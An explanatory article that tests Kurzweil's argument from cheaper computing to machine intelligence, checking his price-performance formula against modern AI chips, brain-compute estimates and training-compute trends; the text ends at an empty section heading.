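# Does the exponential growth of computing extend to AI capability?

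## The argument from cheaper computing to machine intelligence

The amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys has grown roughly exponentially for most of the past century, and several writers have used that growth to forecast the arrival of intelligent machines. The computer scientist Hans Moravec used it to draw a timeline for the evolution of robots in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The best-known version of the argument comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose charts plot computing per dollar against time. The argument is roughly that the curve gives the date when hardware as powerful as a human brain will become affordable, and that machine intelligence will arrive around then or somewhat later. Because the charts plot only hardware, a forecast about AI requires several further steps, and people who agree about the hardware disagree about those steps.

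### Exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Suppose that $1,000 buys 100 units of computing speed in some starting year, and that this amount doubles every two years (its doubling time). The table shows the height of each point on an ordinary chart, where one centimetre represents 100 units, and on a logarithmic chart, where one centimetre represents a doubling.

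| Year | Units of speed for $1,000 | Height on an ordinary axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 200 | 2 cm | 1 cm |
| 4 | 400 | 4 cm | 2 cm |
| 6 | 800 | 8 cm | 3 cm |
| 8 | 1,600 | 16 cm | 4 cm |
| 10 | 3,200 | 32 cm | 5 cm |

After fifty years the buyer gets about 34 million times as much computing as at the start. The ordinary chart would have to be about 335 kilometres tall, and the logarithmic one 25 centimetres. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiples, so exponential growth plots as a straight line whose steepness shows the growth rate.

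Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. The doubling time for a yearly growth rate *g* is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which gives 1.7 years at this rate. But performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Logarithmic charts make such unevenness easy to miss, because even a tenfold difference takes up little room on an axis that spans many powers of ten.

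People are also bad at anticipating exponential growth, which is a large part of why the charts impress them. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The first half of the board holds about 4 billion grains, or one large field's worth, and the whole board holds 18 million trillion. Kurzweil argues that forecasters who judge by the recent past project linear growth when they should project repeated doubling.

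### Moore's law and price-performance

The most famous exponential in computing is the growth in the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component starts to rise again. At any time, then, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling about every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975.

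According to the Computer History Museum's *1965: "Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, and in 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years. People now use "Moore's law" to mean this slower rate of growth in the number of transistors (the switches from which processors are made) on a chip. The prediction has held up well. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling time of 2.03 years. No physical principle guarantees this growth. The museum describes the prediction as self-fulfilling, since the industry adopted it as a target and engineers worked to meet it.

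Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that transistor counts matter to computer buyers only because they affect the speed and cost of computing. Price-performance measures these directly, as computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar, usually in calculations per second per $1,000. Kurzweil prefers it partly because it reflects every kind of innovation that makes a machine faster, such as running many calculations in parallel or keeping frequently needed data close to the processor, while Moore's law reflects only one. It also applies to machines without transistors, so Kurzweil could extend his chart back to the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. Finally, it accounts for changes in price. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, and Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's,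 so the gain per dollar is about 37-fold.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) tracks price-performance for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI work, using purchase prices and theoretical peak speeds. It leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. It also leaves out software improvements, which often bring substantial additional speedups, according to the page.

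### Training a model, running it and testing it

AI researchers measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the total computing used for a task is measured in FLOP.

The distinction matters because an AI model uses computing in two ways, training and inference. A modern model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine how it responds. In training, developers feed the network a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. In inference, the finished model uses those weights to compute an answer from an input. Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives an early example. His team spent years exposing one research computer to thousands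 of hours of recorded speech until it could recognise people talking continuously, after which any personal computer could download the trained patterns in seconds.

Training is the main one-off expense of an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP. A single chip working at 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 3,200 years to do that, so developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. For most of the past decade, AI improved mainly because training runs grew. More recently, developers have also improved models a lot by letting them compute for longer before they answer, so the cost of running a model now affects how well it performs.

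Charts of calculations per second describe the computing needed to run an AI system better than the computing needed to train one. Kurzweil compares a machine's speed with that of a working brain, and his comparison leaves out the computing used in training.

Researchers test what a model can do by giving it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Ideally, the tasks do not appear in the model's training data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to surveying, where it meant a physical mark from which surveyors measured heights. One widely used benchmark consists of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and leading models answer over 90% of them correctly, according to the safety report. When developers speak of a model's performance, they usually mean its scores on benchmarks.

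### Five links

The inference from hardware to machine intelligence comes apart into five claims:

1. Computing gets cheaper.
2. AI developers and users therefore use more of it.
3. The methods for turning computing into AI improve.
4. Performance on the tasks that researchers test rises.
5. That performance amounts to general capability, the ability to do most of what people can do with their minds.

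A hardware curve provides evidence for only the first claim. Few people dispute that computing has become vastly cheaper, though there is debate about the exact rate of the decline and how long it can last. The serious disagreement is about the other four claims.

Cheaper computing need not mean proportionally more computing. The amount people buy equals what they spend multiplied by what each dollar gets them, and spending can rise or fall. Economists describe the response with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, total spending stays constant and use grows just as fast as the price falls. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, thinks that computing has stayed close to that value for decades, which would explain why information technology has kept a broadly constant share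 of the economy. He leaves open whether demand for AI will respond to falling prices in the same way. According to *Moore's Law, past and future*, an essay on the Soft Machines blog, the supply of computing grew exponentially in the 1980s and 1990s and people looked for ways to use it, whereas with AI the demand is growing exponentially and it is unclear whether supply can match it. If that is right, AI's use of computing can grow much faster than prices fall for as long as somebody pays, and a chart of price-performance is a poor guide to that use.

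The safety report lists algorithmic advances as a driver of progress separate from computing and data. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less computing to train than the earlier GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of benchmarks. No one could have predicted that from the price of chips. Cheap hardware surely helps researchers by letting them try more ideas, which is a reason to expect some improvement in methods but not a basis for estimating how fast they will improve.

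There is strong evidence that more computing improves AI performance, since it lets developers train larger models on more data, but how much it helps is hard to estimate. Performance can also jump in ways that trends in computing and other inputs don't show. For example, models abruptly became better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected them to improve gradually with size.

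The last claim is the hardest to test. A person who passes a law examination can usually do many things that the examination leaves out, but this inference is weaker for AI models. The safety report calls their abilities "jagged", meaning that they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some easy ones. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Systems also tend to do worse in real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Scores and general capability may still rise together over the long run, but a rising score does not establish that they do.

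### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil knew that hardware was only part of the argument. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolutionary processes, among which he includes technology, grow exponentially in speed and cost-effectiveness because each stage produces better tools for building the next. Any single technique eventually reaches its limits, he argues, but a new one then takes over and the growth continues. On this view, Moore's law is one episode in a longer history. La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in 1999 Kurzweil expected AI around 2029 and that he reaffirmed the forecast in a 2024 book. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* notes that he also still gives 2045 for the "singularity", the point after which technology advances too fast for anyone to picture what follows.

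In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy hardware with the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023, based on his estimate of the brain's speed. He added that even a large error in that estimate would shift the date by only a few years. A tenfold error amounts to about 3.3 doublings, which take 3.3 years if price-performance doubles every year and between five and six at the rate that Epoch AI measured. But this small margin of error applies only to the hardware date. Kurzweil wrote that matching the brain's computing capacity would not automatically produce human levels of ability, and he called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Machines would also need what he called the software of intelligence. He thought the most compelling way to obtain it was to scan the brain in detail and copy its design, and he expected scanners to improve exponentially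 too. He also mentioned training large neural networks to read, which is much closer to what developers have since done.

Readers have often overlooked the argument's condition about software and remembered only the hardware. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which reposts Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil, summarises the case as progress in both microelectronics and software, but then names Moore's law as the key to all of it.

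### Two questions

A weak version of the argument requires only that cheaper computing makes better AI easier to build, which few people deny. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive from hardware trends requires much more, because each link in the chain from computing to AI capability would have to pass the growth on at a known rate. Exponential growth stays exponential across a link if each doubling of the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor, but it becomes linear if each doubling adds a fixed amount. For example, if computing doubles every two years and each doubling adds two points to a test score, the score rises by one point a year.

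The charts also have no line for AI itself, because it is much less obvious how to measure intelligence than calculation. A census calculator from 1890 and a chip from 2025 both perform calculations, so they can share an axis. A benchmark score stops at 100%, and a system from 1960 could not have been tested on it at all.

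## How Kurzweil's curve is built, and whether it has held

The version of Kurzweil's chart in his 2001 essay plots the price-performance of 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers by year. Kurzweil fitted a curve to the points and extended it past the middle of this century. He used it to predict when $1,000 would buy as much computing as one human brain, and later as much as all human brains together. A quarter of a century later, we can compare the curve with the chips that people actually buy.

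### Forty-nine machines and five technologies

The machines represent five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relay-based machines, vacuum-tube computers, computers made from separate transistors, and computers with integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-shaped course, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

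Kurzweil found that the 49 points curved upwards on a chart with a logarithmic axis, where steady exponential growth would form a straight line. He estimated that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Over twenty years, price-performance grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every two years, and about a millionfold if it doubles every year.

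Moravec saw a similar acceleration in a larger set of machines, the 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 charted in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). He put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and one year by the late 1990s. He and Kurzweil agree on the doubling time at the end of the century but not on when it fell below two years, which Kurzweil dates to 1966 and Moravec to about 1980. Both took their fastest rate from the last few years of their data.

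In 2007, the economist William Nordhaus published a longer series that starts with calculation by hand. He estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, and he found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A sudden break and a gradual acceleration can look similar on a chart with a few dozen scattered points, but they lead to different forecasts. If growth was slow before the war and steady afterwards, the best forecast is a straight line from the 1940s onwards. A smooth curve drawn through both periods projects further acceleration.

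### The model behind the bend

Kurzweil explains the acceleration with a small mathematical model. Its two main variables are *V*, the power of computing per unit of cost, and *W*, the world's stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones:

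V = C1 · W

W = C2 · ∫ V dt

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives dW/dt = C1 · C2 · W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0 · e^(C1·C2·t), where W0 is the initial stock of knowledge. *V* grows at the same rate. This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, so the curve does not bend on a logarithmic plot.

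To get one, Kurzweil adds a third variable, *N*, for spending on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, which is *N* times *V*. Writing *g* for the growth rate of spending and collecting the other constants into *k*, the equation becomes

dW/dt = k · e^(g·t) · W

The growth rate of knowledge is now k · e^(g·t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is

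W = W0 · exp[ (k/g) · (e^(g·t) − 1) ]

This is a true double exponential, with one exponential function inside another. The acceleration comes entirely from growth in spending, so if spending levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

The 2001 essay prints a different solution, whose final line has the form V = a · (b^(c·t))^(d·t). Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, but raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals a · b^(c·d·t²). Its exponent grows with the square of time, so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage as it would in a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, reworks the model with differential equations and does reach a double exponential.

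The slip did not affect his dates, because he took those from a separate formula that is double exponential. But it does show how much such dates depend on the type of acceleration. A curve with a squared exponent can exactly match Kurzweil's formula in 1900, 1950 and 2000, and the two would look almost the same on a chart of the twentieth century. On that curve, $1,000 buys the equivalent of one human brain in 2027, compared with 2023 on Kurzweil's, and the equivalent of all human brains in 2060, compared with 2049.

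A more serious weakness is the assumption that knowledge grows in direct proportion to the computing available. Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because innovations often multiply each other's effects. In the 2005 appendix he also tries growth proportional to *W* raised to a power greater than 1, which makes knowledge infinite at a finite date. He rejects that result because matter and energy seem to be finite.

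Kurzweil does not work through the case of a power below 1, where each advance is harder to find than the last. With constant spending, knowledge would then grow more slowly than any exponential. With exponentially growing spending, it would settle into ordinary exponential growth, because the extra money would offset the increasing difficulty. The model can therefore produce either a straight line or an upward bend on a logarithmic scale, and data is needed to tell which is right.

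### The fitted formula

The formula from which the dates come is the same in the essay and the appendix:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^( 6 · (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11 )

It is easier to read from the inside out. The ratio 20.4/6 is 3.4, so the quantity in front of the −11 starts at 6 in 1900 and multiplies by 3.4 every century. For 2000 it is 20.4, which gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023 the steps are:

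- (2023 − 1900)/100 = 1.23
- 3.4^1.23 ≈ 4.505
- 6 × 4.505 ≈ 27.03
- 27.03 − 11 = 16.03

So under the formula, $1,000 buys about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. The table also shows the doubling time the formula implies at each date.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
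| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the human brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and the human race's at ten billion times that. From the formula he concluded that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023 and the whole race's around 2049, and that the same amounts would cost one cent by 2037 and 2059. All four dates follow from the formula, but elsewhere in the 2001 essay he expected personal computers to match the brain around 2020, and he repeated that date in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). The formula gives only about a twentieth of the required speed by then.

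The essay leaves unclear which kind of calculation the curve counts from 2000 onwards. Kurzweil writes that for this period he assumes "neural net connection" calculations, the simple operations by which an artificial neural network combines its signals. He thought these would cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional calculations, especially on partly analog circuits, and he equated the saving with about six years of progress. Yet the formula contains no hundredfold jump in 2000, and its value for that year is close to what an ordinary personal computer could do. The curve may count conventional calculations throughout, in which case the saving would be additional to the progress it shows. Or the later part may count only neural net calculations, in which case conventional computing could fall a hundredfold below the curve without contradicting it.

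### The curve against real chips

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training AI in 2023, and it is a fair test of either reading because Nvidia designed it for neural networks. Epoch AI puts its price that year at $30,000. Its peak speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are much shorter than the 32-bit or 64-bit numbers used in most scientific computing. That is 6.6 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000. The formula's value for 2023 is about 160 times higher.

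Eight-bit arithmetic already provides much of the saving Kurzweil expected from neural network calculations. Epoch AI explains that the number of bits per value determines how many operations a given area of chip can perform per second, so manufacturers have added low-precision formats. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs only about 67 trillion operations per second, and the shortfall is nearly 5,000-fold.

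Other measurements also fall below the curve, by varying amounts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated in November 2017 that one billion floating-point operations per second cost between $0.03 and $3 on graphics processors. Kurzweil's own data fall short too. He told the radio programme Science Friday that the last point on his updated chart is 135 billion calculations per second per constant dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000.

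| Date | Formula, per $1,000 | Measured, per $1,000 | Formula divided by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13 (AI Impacts, graphics processors) | 7 to 700 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 6.6 × 10^13 (H100, 8-bit) | 160 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.35 × 10^14 (Kurzweil's last point) | 80 |
| End of 2025 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1.75 × 10^14 (Epoch AI's average for AI chips sold, 8-bit) | about 600 |

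The measured figures use recent dollars, and US consumer prices have risen by roughly 80 to 90% since 2000. If Kurzweil's constant dollars are those of about 2000, adjusting for inflation shrinks each of the last three gaps by almost half.

The choice of chip also matters, because Kurzweil plots the best price-performance available and H100s are expensive for their performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that sold for about $1,600, peaks at about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That leaves a shortfall of about 26-fold before correcting for inflation. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. But Google makes the chip for its own use, so the figure reflects what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

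Data-centre chips in 2023 therefore fell short by about two orders of magnitude, and the cheapest hardware by somewhat less. All these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip or module, not the server around it.

Kurzweil's later work suggests that the curve had become too steep. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. But the formula in the book's appendix gives nearly 3 × 10^18 for 2030.

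### Exponential growth without the acceleration

The chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) shows the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023, in constant 2023 dollars. He describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which indicates ordinary exponential growth. According to a note on the chart, approximate figures for earlier devices extend the trend back to the 1880s, but they are left out to keep the machines comparable. The 2001 chart bent because growth was slow in the decades before the war.

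Kurzweil's own figures make it possible to check whether growth sped up after 1939. His first point stands at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar. He also writes that a dollar buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959 and 11,200 times as much as in 2005. Taking 2023 as the endpoint, these figures imply the following doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | about 1.5 years |
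| 1959–2005 | about 1.7 years |
| 2005–2023 | about 1.3 years |

The last figure agrees with the sixteen months that Kurzweil gives in the book. The figures vary somewhat, but they don't show anything close to the fall from three years to one that he reported in 2001. Under the formula, price-performance would have grown by a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times the increase he found. These figures fit Nordhaus's break around the war better than a steady acceleration, although three intervals between individual machines are not enough to decide between the two.

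Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found slower growth still, with price-performance doubling every 2.1 years for graphics processors used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general. Epoch AI's latest estimate for AI chips, also given in its *Trends in AI*, is the 49% annual growth cited in the previous section, which means doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The 11-month doubling time implied by the formula is well below this range.

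Kurzweil's defenders can reply that three years of data are too few to judge a trend more than a century long. Under his theory, growth should slow as one technology matures and pick up again with the next, so a short window may cover only a slow period. The spurts in Epoch AI's data fit that account. In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil added a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second, well above his last plotted point.

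If that figure is also per dollar, it comes to 5 × 10^14 for $1,000, still about a fiftieth of what the formula gives for 2024. To return to the curve, price-performance would have to more than double every year and also make up the shortfall. A new technology might achieve that, but no such jump appears in the data so far.

So exponential growth has continued, but the accelerating growth that the 2001 dates depend on has not. This weakens Kurzweil's timetable more than his basic claim that computing keeps getting cheaper, since price-performance rises more than fiftyfold in a decade even at the slower rate.

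### How much computing a brain does

To turn a hardware curve into a date for AI, Kurzweil also needs a figure for the brain. His 2001 estimate multiplies three numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16

The estimate assumes that most of the brain's computing happens in the connections, and that one event at a connection is equivalent to one calculation in a computer. Merkle's *Brain limits* reaches almost the same total, 10^16 per second, from 10^15 connections, each active about ten times per second. Merkle assumes ten times as many connections as Kurzweil and a twentieth of the activity at each. These differences happen to nearly cancel out, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

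By 2005 Kurzweil had two figures for the computing power needed to simulate a brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 10^16 calculations per second for a "functional" simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does without copying its cells. It gives 10^19 for a simulation that includes the important behaviour of every neuron and connection. The second figure is a thousand times larger because it assumes a thousand calculations each time a connection is active. The hardware dates in the appendix use the lower figure.

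In 2024 he lowered the estimate again, to about 10^14, roughly one two-hundredth of the original. The H100 falls about a hundredfold short of the 2001 curve, but his last plotted point, 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, still reaches the new brain estimate in time to meet the 2023 forecast. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that he changed the estimate to fit the hardware, although Moravec had reached 10^14 by 1998 from a different starting point.

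In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand fairly well what it computes. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplies by that factor to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

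This method compares what the tissue does with a program that does the same thing, which avoids having to estimate how many calculations a nerve signal is worth. Its weak point is the last step, which assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much per unit of volume as the retina does. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls once extrapolating from the retina by number of neurons instead, which gave only 10^13, and expecting a $10,000 computer of that power by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have sufficient hardware in the 2020s. At 10^14 operations per second for $1,000, that forecast has held up well.

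Others think such figures are far too low. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, argues that neuroscientists have found much more computing in the brain than Kurzweil allowed for. He cites, for example, evidence that the branches linking neurons can process information themselves rather than acting merely as passive cables. On his account, a few such discoveries raise the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

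He also argues that neuroscience knowledge doubles about every year, so people in 2005 had less than 1% of the knowledge of 2015. This argument is weak because a lot of new knowledge need not overturn an old estimate. The point about the branches is stronger, but it doesn't establish how much of that activity a machine would have to reproduce to behave like a brain.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy surveyed the main methods of estimating the brain's computing power and drew on conversations with neuroscientists. He concluded that, more likely than not, 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10^21 is needed at below 10%. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, which gives a sense of how uncertain the estimates remain.

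The faster price-performance grows, the less this uncertainty moves the date. Under Kurzweil's formula, raising or lowering the estimate a hundredfold moves the 2023 date by about six years. If price-performance doubles every sixteen months, the shift is about nine years, and if it grows 49% a year, the shift is 11.5 years. The next table applies the formula and Epoch AI's measurements to the main estimates. The last column starts from the 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second that $1,000 bought at the end of 2025 and assumes growth of 49% a year.

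| Brain estimate, calculations per second | Year on the 2001 formula | Year at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec 1998, Kurzweil 2024) | 2016 | about 2024 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 2019 | about 2030 |
| 10^16 (Merkle, Kurzweil 2005) | 2022 | about 2036 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil 2001) | 2023 | about 2038 |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil 2005, full simulation) | 2031 | about 2053 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith, probably not needed) | 2036 | about 2065 |

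The estimates give dates that span twenty years under Kurzweil's formula and about forty at the measured growth rate. Uncertainty in the growth rate adds several more years. For the 2001 estimate, Epoch AI's confidence interval gives dates from about 2035 to 2041. Kurzweil's claim that a large error would shift the date by only a few years therefore depended largely on an acceleration that has not appeared.

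The $1,000 threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Ten H100s have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^16 operations per second and cost about $300,000 in 2023. That is too much for a household but little for an AI company, so when a developer can afford a brain's worth of computing depends as much on its budget as on the curve.

### The insect that did not appear

Kurzweil's charts also label simpler brains, so the comparison can be tested before machines reach the human level. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, points out that the curve has $1,000 buying the computing power of an insect brain in 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, recognise a particular kind of flower, collect nectar and find its way home. A machine with the same abilities would make a formidable military drone. Yet the drones over Ukraine in 2024 still relied on remote control, he writes, although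 armies had every reason to want something better. He concludes that the forecast was at least 23 years late, and that if the same delay applies to humans, we should not expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

Moving the insect label later on the curve does little to answer him. The formula gives about 4.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for 2001, and by 2024, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought roughly 20,000 times that. Hardware alone could explain the delay only if the insect estimate were wrong by more than four orders of magnitude. Moravec's figure makes the delay even harder to explain, because he equates insect brainpower with 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), which $1,000 bought by about 1990, by Kurzweil's account.

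A defender can fairly answer that the label marks only an amount of computing. Kurzweil said explicitly that hardware was not enough, so the delay in matching an insect's abilities suggests that the software took longer. But then the chart cannot be used to forecast abilities, because if the software for an insect can arrive more than two decades after the hardware, nothing on the chart indicates how long the software for a human will take.

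Moravec offers a better defence, that AI researchers were not using the computing power the curve made available. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* he complains that advanced AI and robotics systems had been stuck at 1 MIPS for decades. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes how researchers used falling prices to buy cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones. A 1 MIPS computer cost a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. The power available to robots began to grow around 1990 and reached 100 MIPS in expensive workstations by the middle of the decade. Robots then started to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. This supports the idea that abilities follow hardware once researchers use more of it, but it does not explain why military drones still lacked a bee's abilities in 2024, when far more computing was available.

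Piekniewski's evidence is also limited, because he judges the whole field by one kind of machine. A drone has to carry its computer and battery, a constraint that a chart of speed per dollar doesn't show. Armies may keep a human operator for legal or tactical reasons. He dates human-like intelligence by assuming that a 23-year delay for insects holds for people, but he doesn't explain why it should.

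The order in which machines have gained abilities is harder to reconcile with the labels. The labels rank brains by computing power, which suggests that machines should match insects first and humans much later. Language models now answer undergraduate exam questions and write computer programs, and they reached that level at a time when, according to Piekniewski, no one had yet built a mechanical bee.

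## How much of AI's computing growth comes from cheaper hardware

Kurzweil's charts show how much computing $1,000 buys each year. As hardware has become cheaper, AI developers have also raised their budgets, and most of the growth in their computing has come from this extra spending. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million.

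### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models, the total FLOP used to train them, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is roughly a 10,000-fold increase over the whole period. If developers had kept their budgets fixed and got 40% more computing per dollar each year, the increase would have been about sevenfold.

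Figures for individual models are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used 24 times as much compute, which works out to 3.9-fold growth a year, slightly below the trend.

Developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model. Epoch AI works out the total from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Where it knows neither, it infers the total from the model's benchmark scores. On models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than four for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. Totals inferred this way can't be used as evidence that more computing raises benchmark scores.

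Estimates are missing for the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the details private. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) noted that data on such models had been limited since early 2025. The trend implies a training run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has done one that large.

Fivefold growth also describes the largest training runs better than it describes the best models, which don't always come from the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 55% a year. Developers had found that training models in reasoning after the main run improved them with much less computing. Epoch AI expected the old trend to return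 once this stage became a large part of total training compute.

### Four factors

Training compute can be written as a product:

training compute = price-performance × money spent on hardware × share of the hardware's life used × utilisation

- Price-performance here is the number of FLOP that a dollar's worth of hardware could perform at peak speed over its whole useful life. If chips last equally long from one generation to the next, it grows at the same rate as calculations per second per dollar.
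- Money spent on hardware is the purchase price of all the machines used in the run.
- The share of life used is the length of the run divided by the useful life of the machines.
- Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the machines actually reach.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of computing time on H100 chips. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had 200,000 chips of this class, and the hardware cost about $7 billion. If all 200,000 chips were used to train Grok 4, the run took 51 days. The table assumes that the machines last four years.

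| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Price-performance | 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar |
| Money spent on hardware | $7 billion |
| Share of life used | 3.5% |
| Utilisation | 57% |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The 57% is the value that makes the other estimates agree. It is rather high, which may mean that xAI used a faster, lower-precision number format for part of the work, or that one of the estimates is wrong. Multiplying the second and third factors gives $245 million worth of hardware used up. Epoch AI's $490 million is higher because it is based on the price of renting the chips, which also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit.

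### Faster machines and cheaper machines

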